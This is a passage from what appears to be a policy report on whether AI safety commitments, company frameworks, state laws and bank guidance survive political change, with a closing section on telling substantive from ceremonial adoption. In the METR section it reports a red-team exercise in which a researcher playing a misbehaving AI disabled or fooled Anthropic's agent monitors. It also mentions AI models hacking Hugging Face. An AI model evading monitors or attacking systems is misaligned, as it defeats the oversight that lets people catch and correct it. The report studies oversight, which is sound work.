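No company with enough evidence to judge clearly cut back on any of the three practices. But this doesn't show that companies continued them because of the 2023 promises. Models became much better at hacking over the same period, which gave companies and the government new reasons to test them, and the Trump administration also wanted this testing. Research on bias would be a better test of whether a promise outlasts its sponsor, but no scorecard reports it separately.

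### The AI Safety Index and the Seoul commitments

The Index is broader than Wang and colleagues' review and depends more on opinion. Staff at the institute gather evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, using news reports and outside tests as well as company documents. Seven experts then grade the areas they know best from A to F, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages the grades. The table covers only five of the six Accord signatories because the Index does not include Nvidia.

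| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |

Small changes in these grades deserve little attention. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and xAI missed a passing grade by 0.05. Since the winter, the institute had also added indicators on serious incidents and military use, so a company's grade could fall without a change in its conduct. The fall in xAI's grade is more meaningful because the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The company also did not answer the institute's survey, for the first time since the first edition.

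The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral, a French company that came last, told Axios that the approach penalises developers who release their models openly and leave customers to add safety controls. This is a reasonable objection to some indicators, but it does not explain why a company would have no published safety framework.

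That omission matters because Mistral had promised to publish one. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Mistral and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, committed to publishing frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. Sixteen months after that deadline, the Index was still recommending that both companies publish a full framework. This is one of the few broken promises that a public scorecard can establish with some confidence, because outsiders can check whether a framework has been published.

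A published framework may also have little effect. The institute's reviewers judged frameworks using indicators from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates them. The indicators cover whether a company sets measurable limits on risk, links those limits to specific safeguards and makes someone responsible. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI connecting a breach of its limits to a decision about releasing the model. On that evidence, xAI formally kept its Seoul promise, but its framework might never stop a release.

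### Companies rewrite their own policies

The leading developers have also revised their own safety policies several times, so a change made after a new president takes office may be unrelated to politics.

| Company | First policy | Later versions | Additions | Weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Several, including February 2026 | Regular risk reports with outside review | Weaker promise to pause |
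| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 | Broader evaluations | Requirements may change if a competitor releases a risky model without similar safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | February and September 2025 | Manipulation, misalignment and use of models inside the company | Weaker promise to pause |

The most important change is that, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approach their red lines for dangerous models. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

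The weakening of these commitments looks more commercial than political. The deletions the White House ordered in 2025 did not concern promises to pause, and a condition about competitors suggests fear of losing ground to them. AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* also attributes the weaker commitments to growing profit incentives, though its readers are mostly people already worried about AI risk.

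Anthropic's behaviour in early 2026 supports this reading. In the same period that it loosened its policy, it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. A company trying mainly to please the government would have been very unlikely to refuse. A political explanation fits the removal of the bias pledge in 2025 better, since the removal came soon after the change of president and concerned a subject the new administration disliked.

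The two causes can still overlap. A company gives up less by promising to pause alone if it expects the law to restrain its competitors soon, and an administration opposed to regulation makes such a law less likely. Military work is even harder to classify because the government is both sponsor and customer. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Some of that happened under Biden, so the change of president cannot explain all of it.

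The number of revisions is a poor guide to whether a policy has improved. Google DeepMind's framework came to cover more risks, but its promise to pause became weaker. Its score would rise if reviewers counted the risks covered, but fall if they assessed what the company must do when a model crosses a limit.

### What METR could see inside Anthropic

Reviewers with access to internal evidence can check things that reviewers compiling a public scorecard cannot. The clearest example is how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic covers this speedup in its risk reports because, if models start doing much of the work of building better ones, dangerous capabilities could arrive before the company has prepared for them.

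METR (2026) reviewed that part of the February 2026 report, using some non-public material, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected that staff surveys of this kind rarely give well-calibrated answers, and that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated all of it (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to change the public text, and wrote separate reviews of the existing and anticipated versions.

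Anthropic's next report, published in August, ran to 186 pages. In it, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. It was less confident in that rating than before, partly because its models had reached the top scores on its best tests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog.

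In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* and concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The August report used a slightly different measure, since a company could do research twice as fast without its models improving twice as fast. But a reviewer compiling a public scorecard would probably have given the August report full marks for discussing the risk, and would have had no way to tell that the estimate was too low.

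On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had reached its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. METR's findings may have contributed, but the timing alone does not establish that.

Access also helps answer more practical questions. Earlier in 2026 a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model and, "with modest effort", disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's AI agents. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so it would be very hard for a current model to do the same. METR could not have learned either of these things by reading Anthropic's description of its monitoring.

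Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Companies also decide whether to let METR in, and they supply the access and computing credits it uses. METR therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with them, although in this case it published a finding that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid.

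Outside reviewers also depend on what a company notices about itself. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses, and therefore revised its assessment of chemical and biological risks for the earlier period. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) gave the company credit for disclosing so much that it did not have to. A scorecard that marks companies down for every admitted fault would discourage such disclosure and make a competitor that had the same gap but did not report it look safer.

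### Steps taken since the Accord

The Accord initially set no deadlines. Its six signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The agreement followed a meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

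By 6 December, no signatory appears to have named an auditor under the Accord or announced a new board committee to carry it out. No audit had been published. The first deadline had not yet passed, so this is not evidence that the companies have failed to comply.

Avani Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the independent assessments and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited assessments and would benefit from a rule requiring them, but the experiment in Gujarat gives her concern some support. Auditors there reported much more honestly once the companies they inspected no longer chose and paid them. If each AI company hires its own auditor, it will recreate the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

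The same appointment could have different effects at different companies. Before the Accord, Anthropic already sent its risk reports to its board and to outside reviewers, so it might meet much of the Accord's text by renaming existing work. The Future of Life Institute had urged Google DeepMind to set up an independent audit and Meta to create a way to audit its safety framework. The institute's reviewers found no meaningful safety team at xAI, which would need to put some controls in place before an auditor could assess them.

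## Laws, regulators, customers and industry bodies that keep requirements in force

Companies can ignore a voluntary framework, but this may become costly once a law, a regulator or a customer refers to it. For example, a state may protect companies that follow the AI RMF from penalties, or a bank may require its software suppliers to follow it. Such a law or contract stays in force when NIST edits the framework, but the edit may change what a company has to do, depending on how the law or contract refers to the framework.

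### Three ways to refer to a framework

A state legislature might create a safe harbour that protects lenders from discrimination penalties if they follow the AI RMF. The wording of the law's reference to the framework would matter if NIST later deleted Measure 2.11, which covers fairness and bias.

| Wording in the law | Effect of deleting Measure 2.11 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| "Version 1.0 of the AI RMF" | None, because the law still refers to the old text | The law also preserves mistakes and outdated advice |
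| "The latest version of the AI RMF" | A lender can qualify without considering bias | The White House can change the effect of a state law |
| "The AI RMF or another recognised framework" | A lender can use the edited text or one that still covers bias | Companies may choose whichever framework asks least of them |

Even a reference to version 1.0 would not guarantee that a company tests for bias, because that version lets the company document a risk instead of measuring it.

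A legislature can also set a minimum standard by accepting only frameworks at least as strict as the law itself. If revisions cut too much from a framework, it would no longer qualify. But someone has to compare the framework with the law, and a company may learn only in court that its framework fell short.

### Colorado drops its reference to NIST

Colorado used two of these forms in its 2024 AI act, *Senate Bill 24-205*. The act required a company using AI to help decide on loans, jobs or housing to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the "latest version" of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognised framework at least as strict as the act. The state's attorney general could also designate a framework.

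The act gave a company a defence if it found a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review and fixed it. The company also had to comply with both the latest AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent or designated framework. The act set a minimum standard for the alternatives but not for NIST's own text, so a heavily edited AI RMF would still have counted.

An edit by NIST would probably not have ended bias testing in Colorado, however, because the act required similar work independently of Measure 2.11. Every year, a lender had to assess each system's risk of discrimination and check that the system was not causing any. If it discovered that a system had caused discrimination, it had to tell the attorney general within 90 days.

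Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. The legislature had postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). The AI company xAI then sued, and a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The attorney general had agreed to the pause, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which had passed both houses by large majorities.

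Polis called the original act complex when he signed it, and companies lobbied hard against it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also links the repeal to wider concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not mention NIST or ISO. It drops the risk management programme, the yearly assessments and the defence. From 1 January 2027, a lender will have to tell applicants that it uses automated technology and, within 30 days of a refusal, explain the technology's role in it. Applicants will be able to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and must not simply defer to the system.

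These rights may help someone the lender has wrongly refused. But the lender could respect all of them without comparing approval rates across groups, and a reviewer who sees one file at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern. The legal reason to run the bias test is now Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination law, which the replacement act leaves in force. Complying with the act is no defence against a claim under that law.

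Version 1.0 of the AI RMF has thus outlasted the Colorado provisions that cited it. State legislators can still change or repeal a requirement that a statute protects from NIST's edits. Companies that had begun preparing for the 2024 act may have kept some of that work, though they no longer had to.

### Texas follows the most recent version

The Texas AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, contains a safe harbour that NIST could change directly by editing its Generative AI Profile. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a company can escape liability for a violation it discovers through internal review if it substantially complies with the "most recent version" of that profile or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework.

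Texas sets no minimum content for the NIST profile or for the other recognised frameworks a company can choose. If NIST removed information integrity from the profile, a company could ignore it and still qualify under the statute. The company could instead choose ISO/IEC 42001, or argue that version 1.0 of the AI RMF remains a recognised framework after NIST replaces it. The statute doesn't settle whether that argument would work.

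The safe harbour gives companies less reason to follow NIST's framework than it first appears to. It also protects a company that follows no framework, if the company discovers a violation through testing or through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred. The lender's best protection might therefore be its testing, whatever happens to the framework that originally prompted it.

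However, Texas gives the lender little reason to look for an approval gap. Its law bans AI only where a company intends to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. A federally insured bank also counts as compliant with the ban if it obeys banking law. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* reports that legislators began with a bill that regulated high-risk systems extensively, then narrowed it.

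The law may still encourage companies to keep records. After a complaint, the attorney general can ask for the metrics a company uses to evaluate a system, the system's known limitations and how the company monitors it after launch. The attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix a violation before seeking penalties, which reach $200,000 for a violation that cannot be cured. Short and Toffel found that American industrial plants were more likely to keep promises to police themselves when regulators watched closely, so the law's effect may depend on how often the attorney general asks for this information.

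### California makes companies follow their own frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with their own safety frameworks. The duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must describe how they approach national and international standards, but the law does not require them to follow any particular external framework or standard.

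The framework has to cover several subjects:

- the capabilities that could make a model catastrophically dangerous, and how the company tests for them
- the safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before release or extensive internal use
- the use of outside assessors
- the protection of unreleased model weights
- the response to serious incidents

The legislature defines a "catastrophic" risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carries out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The law doesn't cover bias or false information unless they contribute to such an incident.

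This turns a company's voluntary promise into a legal duty, but lets the company decide how much to promise. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore weaken a promise to pause dangerous work without permission, as long as it published its reasons. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Even for the smallest company covered, one maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so publicity may deter companies more than the fine.

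The law also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law or a serious danger. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for such reports and must generally share the reports with directors every quarter. The technology workers Ali and colleagues interviewed found it personally risky to raise ethical problems. California law now protects some of their colleagues, but not staff who work only on bias.

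A California provision shows how a legislature can use federal guidance without accepting every later edit. The state's emergency services office may let developers report incidents under a federal document whose reporting standards are equivalent to or stricter than the state's. If a federal edit makes those standards weaker than the state's, the office must withdraw its approval, and developers would then have to follow California's own reporting rules.

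### The federal government can still override the states

Lowenstein Sandler describes a Trump administration executive order that challenges state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the federal government can challenge the law in court, and Congress can override it. When signing the Texas law in 2025, the Texas Office of the Governor noted that Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. California's law does not apply where federal law overrides it.

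California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a frontier developer's contract with the federal government. A federal purchasing contract could therefore override some of the state's requirements even if Congress never acted.

Federal purchasing rules push companies in two directions. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test high-impact AI systems and assess their likely effects before using them, then monitor the systems in use, which gives suppliers a reason to keep similar tests and records. But an order Trump signed on the same day as the AI Action Plan, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that can distort a model's answers.

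The order may discourage frontier developers from adjusting how models portray different groups, or from publishing research that an official might see as political. It does not ban bias tests, and a company might need new ones to show that its model treats political views evenly. The order covers language models, not the lender's credit model, and a lender that sells nothing to the government has no such contract to lose.

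### Bank examiners and their guidance

Large banks have another reason to test models, because federal examiners can inspect their files. From 2011 the main reference for this work was guidance on model risk. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced that guidance.

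The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps many familiar practices. Independent experts should question a model and have enough influence to get it changed. Banks generally validate a model before its first use, compare its output with actual outcomes, and monitor it for declining performance. They should do the same for models they buy, so a vendor may have to supply test results even if it has never read the AI RMF. These expectations would remain if NIST deleted the framework's subcategories on testing.

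However, the guidance is not binding. The regulators state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of the law or an unsafe practice. A bank that stopped validating its credit model would therefore not be criticized for ignoring the guidance, but it could still face consequences if it made bad loans as a result.

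The guidance also supports accuracy more clearly than fairness. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" and has no section on discrimination. A bank could count bias as a model risk because a biased model can lead to costly lawsuits and lost customers, but it would have to make that connection itself. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance issues, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*.

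Bank guidance is thus another voluntary text that its sponsor has rewritten. The Federal Reserve attributes the changes to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, so the rewrite was not clearly political. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old text. After 15 years, many presumably have validation teams that no longer need its instructions.

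The new guidance will be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and agents. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objects that this leaves bankers to work out many of the hardest problems alone.

In November 2026 the OCC partly filled this gap with a framework for its examiners. It covers uses of AI from credit decisions to customer service, and suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm. Examiners can ask about testing, human oversight, compliance and independent challenge, but banks do not have to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Most of the controls were already familiar to examiners. The framework calls the technology Super Intelligence throughout, as the September order required.

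### Discrimination law and the European Union

American discrimination law gives employers and lenders reasons, independent of NIST, to test for bias, and those reasons are now stronger for employers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact for credit by changing a rule in 2026, but a regulator cannot do the same for employment because Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991. Lenders still cannot legally discriminate on purpose, and mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims.

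Applicants and employees can bring many of these claims themselves, so federal agencies are not the only source of pressure on companies to test their models. But an applicant who never learns how a model treated other people will struggle to recognise discrimination, let alone prove it.

The European Union will require much more direct checks. Its AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, and many hiring tools, as high-risk. A company that develops such a system will have to manage the system's risks throughout its life, examine the data for possible bias and meet standards of accuracy. These duties will apply to a bank that builds such a model for use in the EU, but not to a lender that operates only in Ohio.

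The EU also controls which editions of the technical standards supporting the Act have legal effect. European standards bodies write the standards, and the EU lists particular editions in its Official Journal. Authorities presume that a company following a listed edition meets the requirements it covers. This presumption does not apply to a revised edition until the EU lists it, so a US edit to the AI RMF cannot change the European duty.

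However, EU institutions agreed in May 2026 to delay the high-risk duties, as Goodwin notes. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If NIST publishes its revision before the credit-scoring duties start, a multinational bank may spend many months with neither Measure 2.11 nor an applicable European duty.

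### Customers' contracts and insurers

A contract can refer to a framework in the same three ways as a law. Suppose the lender buys its credit model from a software company. If the contract requires version 1.0 of the AI RMF, the supplier must follow that text until the contract ends. If it requires the framework "as amended", the supplier can drop whatever NIST deletes. If it accepts an equivalent framework, the supplier can choose one, perhaps the one its other customers prefer. The lender could avoid relying on a framework by stating what it wants in the contract, such as a comparison of approval rates before every update.

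Colorado's new law may lead more customers to ask for such evidence. It voids contract terms that make another party pay when a developer or deployer discriminates in violation of state law. A lender that misuses a model therefore cannot rely on its supplier to cover the cost, and the supplier cannot pass the cost of its own mistakes to the lender. Each has a reason to check the other's work, although a small lender may have little power to demand test results from a large supplier.

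The same law leaves companies free to buy insurance. Insurers, unlike NIST, could in principle charge more to companies that don't test their models. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT which found that lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% in the United States between 2021 and 2025. The report also found large gaps in standard policies.

These figures suggest growing demand for cover, but not that insurers reward good practice. An insurer worried about AI claims can inspect a company's controls or simply exclude AI from the policy. A company whose policy excludes AI bears those losses itself, so it has some reason to be careful, but nobody outside the company checks whether it is.

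### A standards body for frontier developers

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had proposed in July that an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, would test the most powerful systems before release.

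The model for an AI industry body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency approves its rules. An AI body without such powers would more closely resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years.

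Such a body could protect safety tests from a change of president, because its members would write the standards. The members could also weaken the standards together. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and asked who would write the rules and whose interests the rules would protect. A small company might have to pay for tests that its larger rivals had designed around their own products.

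Industry-funded tests can still be reliable if companies pay into a common fund and cannot choose their testers, as in Gujarat's reformed system. In September, the companies had not settled these details, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not yet agreed on how to proceed with the rest of the industry.

### Which safety content has other support

The table compares the support each kind of safety content would still have if NIST and the White House stopped asking for it, and excludes European duties that have not yet taken effect.

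| Safety content | Other support in the United States | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Severe misuse and loss of control | California's law on frontier developers | Each company sets and can change its own limits |
| Accuracy of credit models | Bank examiners, and lenders' own losses on bad loans | Weaker for small lenders and new kinds of AI |
| Bias in hiring | Federal and state employment law, and New York City's audits | Applicants rarely see the evidence |
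| Bias in lending | Fair housing law, state law and the ban on deliberate discrimination | The federal credit regulator has dropped disparate impact |
| False information spread with AI | The Texas safe harbour, for companies that choose NIST's profile | An edit to the profile removes the subject |
| Environmental impact | The same Texas provision | The same |
| Diverse risk teams | None among these provisions | Rules for federal contractors may discourage them |

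Laws, regulators, customers and industry bodies give the strongest support to work on harms that the 2025 order did not ask NIST to delete from the AI RMF. Companies would probably continue this work if the framework were edited, but NIST was also least likely to cut the passages that support it.

By contrast, the provisions in the table would give a company no reason to keep working on misinformation or environmental impact if an edit removed them from the profile. The Texas law refers to the profile's most recent version, so the legal incentive would change along with the text. A company might still continue this work because its customers or staff care about it.

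Bias testing falls between these groups. An employer would still have a strong reason to compare selection rates if NIST deleted Measure 2.11. A lender's reason would depend on what it sells and where, since a mortgage lender faces disparate-impact claims that a car-loan company may not. For a car-loan company in a state without its own disparate-impact rule, the credit regulator's 2026 decision probably removed more legal pressure to test than any edit by NIST could.

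## Signs that distinguish substantive from ceremonial adoption

A car-loan company in a state without its own disparate-impact rule may keep testing for bias after NIST deletes Measure 2.11, even though few laws require it to. An outsider can judge whether it does only from what the company lets people see. A good sign of substantive adoption is common among companies that changed their practice, rare among those that did not, and hard to fake. A published policy usually meets only the first condition.

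### How much one sign can tell

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 companies claim to have adopted the AI RMF, but only 300 have changed how they work. Of those 300, 90% have published an AI policy, compared with 80% of the other 700. Similarly, 40% of the 300 have documented delaying a release because of a bad test result, compared with 5% of the 700.

| Sign | Substantive adopters that show it | Other adopters that show it | Chance that a company showing it is substantive |
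|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | 270 of 300 | 560 of 700 | 270 ÷ 830 = 33% |
| Documented delay | 120 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 120 ÷ 155 = 77% |

Seeing the policy raises the estimate only from 30% to about 33%, while seeing the delay raises it to about 77%. The difference comes from the ratio between the two rates, 1.125 for the policy (90 ÷ 80) and 8 for the delay (40 ÷ 5). How common a sign is overall doesn't matter much.

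The absence of a sign is also evidence. Of the 170 companies with no policy, 30 are substantive adopters, so a missing policy lowers the estimate to 18%, a bigger change than a published policy makes. A missing delay lowers it only to 21%, because most substantive adopters never had to delay anything. A reviewer who required a delay would wrongly reject 180 of the 300 substantive adopters.

Ten independent signs as weak as the policy would raise the estimate to 58%. But a policy, a job title and a training course often come from a single project by one consultant, in which case they provide little more evidence than one sign would.

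The rates can also change once companies know what reviewers are looking for. If reviewers start rewarding delays, some companies will describe an ordinary schedule slip as a safety decision. If the rate among the other 700 companies rose from 5% to 20%, a documented delay would raise the estimate only to 46%. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) lists this kind of gaming among the problems that any signal from an AI developer faces, and argues that statements of ethical commitment show ethical intent only if the companies that make them reliably behave accordingly.

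### Costly to fake

An expensive sign can still be easy to fake. If a certificate costs every company $50,000, a careless company with enough money can buy one. A log of past bias tests takes little extra work for a lender that runs the tests, but a lender that doesn't would have to invent dates, data and results that agree with each other. This difference in effort makes the log a useful sign, as it does for education in Spence's example.

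Rosenstock distinguishes between signals that arise naturally from a company's work and signals designed for the purpose, and notes that relying on the natural ones greatly restricts the choice. Natural signals seem preferable for checking a lender, where they exist. Rosenstock also notes that a very expensive signal may be incompatible with competitive success, so a reviewer who demanded one might mostly be measuring companies' wealth.

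Scholars of international relations have studied a similar problem, since governments also have reasons to doubt each other's promises. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (2023) applied four of their mechanisms to AI:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model.
- Sunk costs are built in from the start, such as the price of a test facility.
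- Instalment costs fall due later, such as the cost of continued verification.
- Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can recover some of them depending on what it does next. Investment in models that are easier to interpret is one example.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, ran experiments on four ways that costs can make a signal more credible. All four could work when the costs were high, but only reducible costs could when the costs were low. An audience can still be wrong to believe a credible signal.

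The lender's bias test resembles a reducible cost. The lender can recover part of the expense by finding good customers its model had refused, but only if it acts on the results. An investor might therefore trust a modest testing programme more if the lender can show what it gained from the tests.

### Nine signs in order

The table ranks nine candidate signs from most to least informative. Nobody has measured how often each sign appears at substantive and ceremonial adopters of an AI framework, so the ranking is a judgement that relies heavily on evidence from older programmes.

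| Sign | Evidence for it | How to fake it | Visible to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Records of changed decisions | Almost the definition of substantive adoption, though little research tests it | Present a commercial or technical delay as a safety decision | Rarely |
| 2. Outside auditors with access | Auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly once plants no longer chose and paid them | Choose a friendly auditor or narrow the task | Yes, if the auditor may publish |
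| 3. Authority to stop a release | Kalev and colleagues found that diversity programmes worked better where somebody was responsible | Appoint somebody who will never use it | The rule sometimes, its use rarely |
| 4. Staff and budget | Full-time diversity staff preceded gains for women and Black managers | Relabel people who already work there | Partly |
| 5. Reported incidents | A company often has to look for a fault to find it | Report trivial faults and omit serious ones | Only the reported ones |
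| 6. Certificates | Mixed results for ISO 14001, none measurable for Responsible Care | Prepare the paperwork before each audit | Yes |
| 7. Job titles | Weak unless staff and authority come with the title | Rename an existing post | Yes |
| 8. Policy text | Affirmative action plans had small effects | Copy a template | Yes |
| 9. Training | Diversity training had no measurable benefit on average | Count attendance | If the company advertises it |

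The signs near the bottom are the easiest for outsiders to see. A political edit is also likely to change them first, since a company can rewrite a policy or a job title in an afternoon. Someone who followed only those signs after NIST's revision could see many changes without learning much about what companies do.

A useful record of a changed decision gives the date, the test result, the person who decided and what the company would otherwise have done. Companies seldom publish all of this. One partial example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged too capable at hacking for broad release. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model in April 2026 and gave access only to selected technology partners. Outsiders could see that the model existed and was not for sale to them, but not how much revenue Anthropic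 gave up. A restricted launch also brings publicity and closer ties with the chosen partners.

The terms of an outside auditor's access are a better sign of substantive adoption than the auditor's name. *AI真的跑太快？*, from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), reports that in September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with desks, badges, company computers and roughly the same access as its internal risk team. Under that promise, they could publish key findings without Anthropic editing them. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with such evaluators. Such an arrangement is hard to fake for long if the evaluators use their freedom to publish. An unwelcome finding, like METR's on Anthropic's acceleration, is better evidence of their independence than the contract.

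Authority to stop a release is hard to judge until somebody uses it. If a lender's head of model risk has not blocked a model in three years, the models may have been good or the head may have no real power to block them. Useful evidence includes whether that person ever asked for a change and got it, and whether anyone who blocked a profitable launch still works there.

Staff numbers are more informative when people move from work the company values highly. In November, Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It had already moved dozens in the preceding months. Giving 100 existing safety staff a new title would have been a much smaller sacrifice. But outsiders depend on Anthropic for the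 number, and they can't easily tell what the employees do after the move.

Incident reports can make a company look safer or less safe than it is. Suppose a careful company has 10 incidents in a year, finds 8 and reports them all, while a careless one has 20, finds 2 and reports both. The careless company reports a quarter as many incidents even though it had twice as many. A better measure is the share of known incidents that the company found before a customer or journalist did. A company could improve that figure by reporting many trivial faults, so a reviewer also has to check how serious the faults were.

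The last four signs become somewhat more useful with a follow-up question about each. A certificate's stated scope might cover a lender's customer-service chatbot but not its credit model. A head of responsible AI might have twelve staff or none. A training course means more if an employee can afterwards explain whom to call when a bias test fails. If a policy names a limit and the person who must act on it, an outsider can later check whether the company followed it, which isn't possible with a paragraph of principles.

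### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

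Several facts suggest that the delay was sincere. According to Amodei, no incident had forced it. OpenAI paused training for two weeks earlier in the year, but only after models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) noted in a Fortune newsletter. Almost any developer might stop after that, so such a pause is weaker evidence of its ordinary practice. Anthropic also made other sacrifices, pausing the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and moving the 100 staff. Its shares had begun trading only eleven days earlier, so a false statement about its plans could embarrass it and lead investors to sue.

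There is also reason for doubt, because outsiders do not know Anthropic's original schedule. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent this time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would probably expose a deception that large. The release pause began only after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers already had new models to buy. Investors did not seem to treat the announcement as expensive either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), although share prices move for many reasons, especially so soon after a listing.

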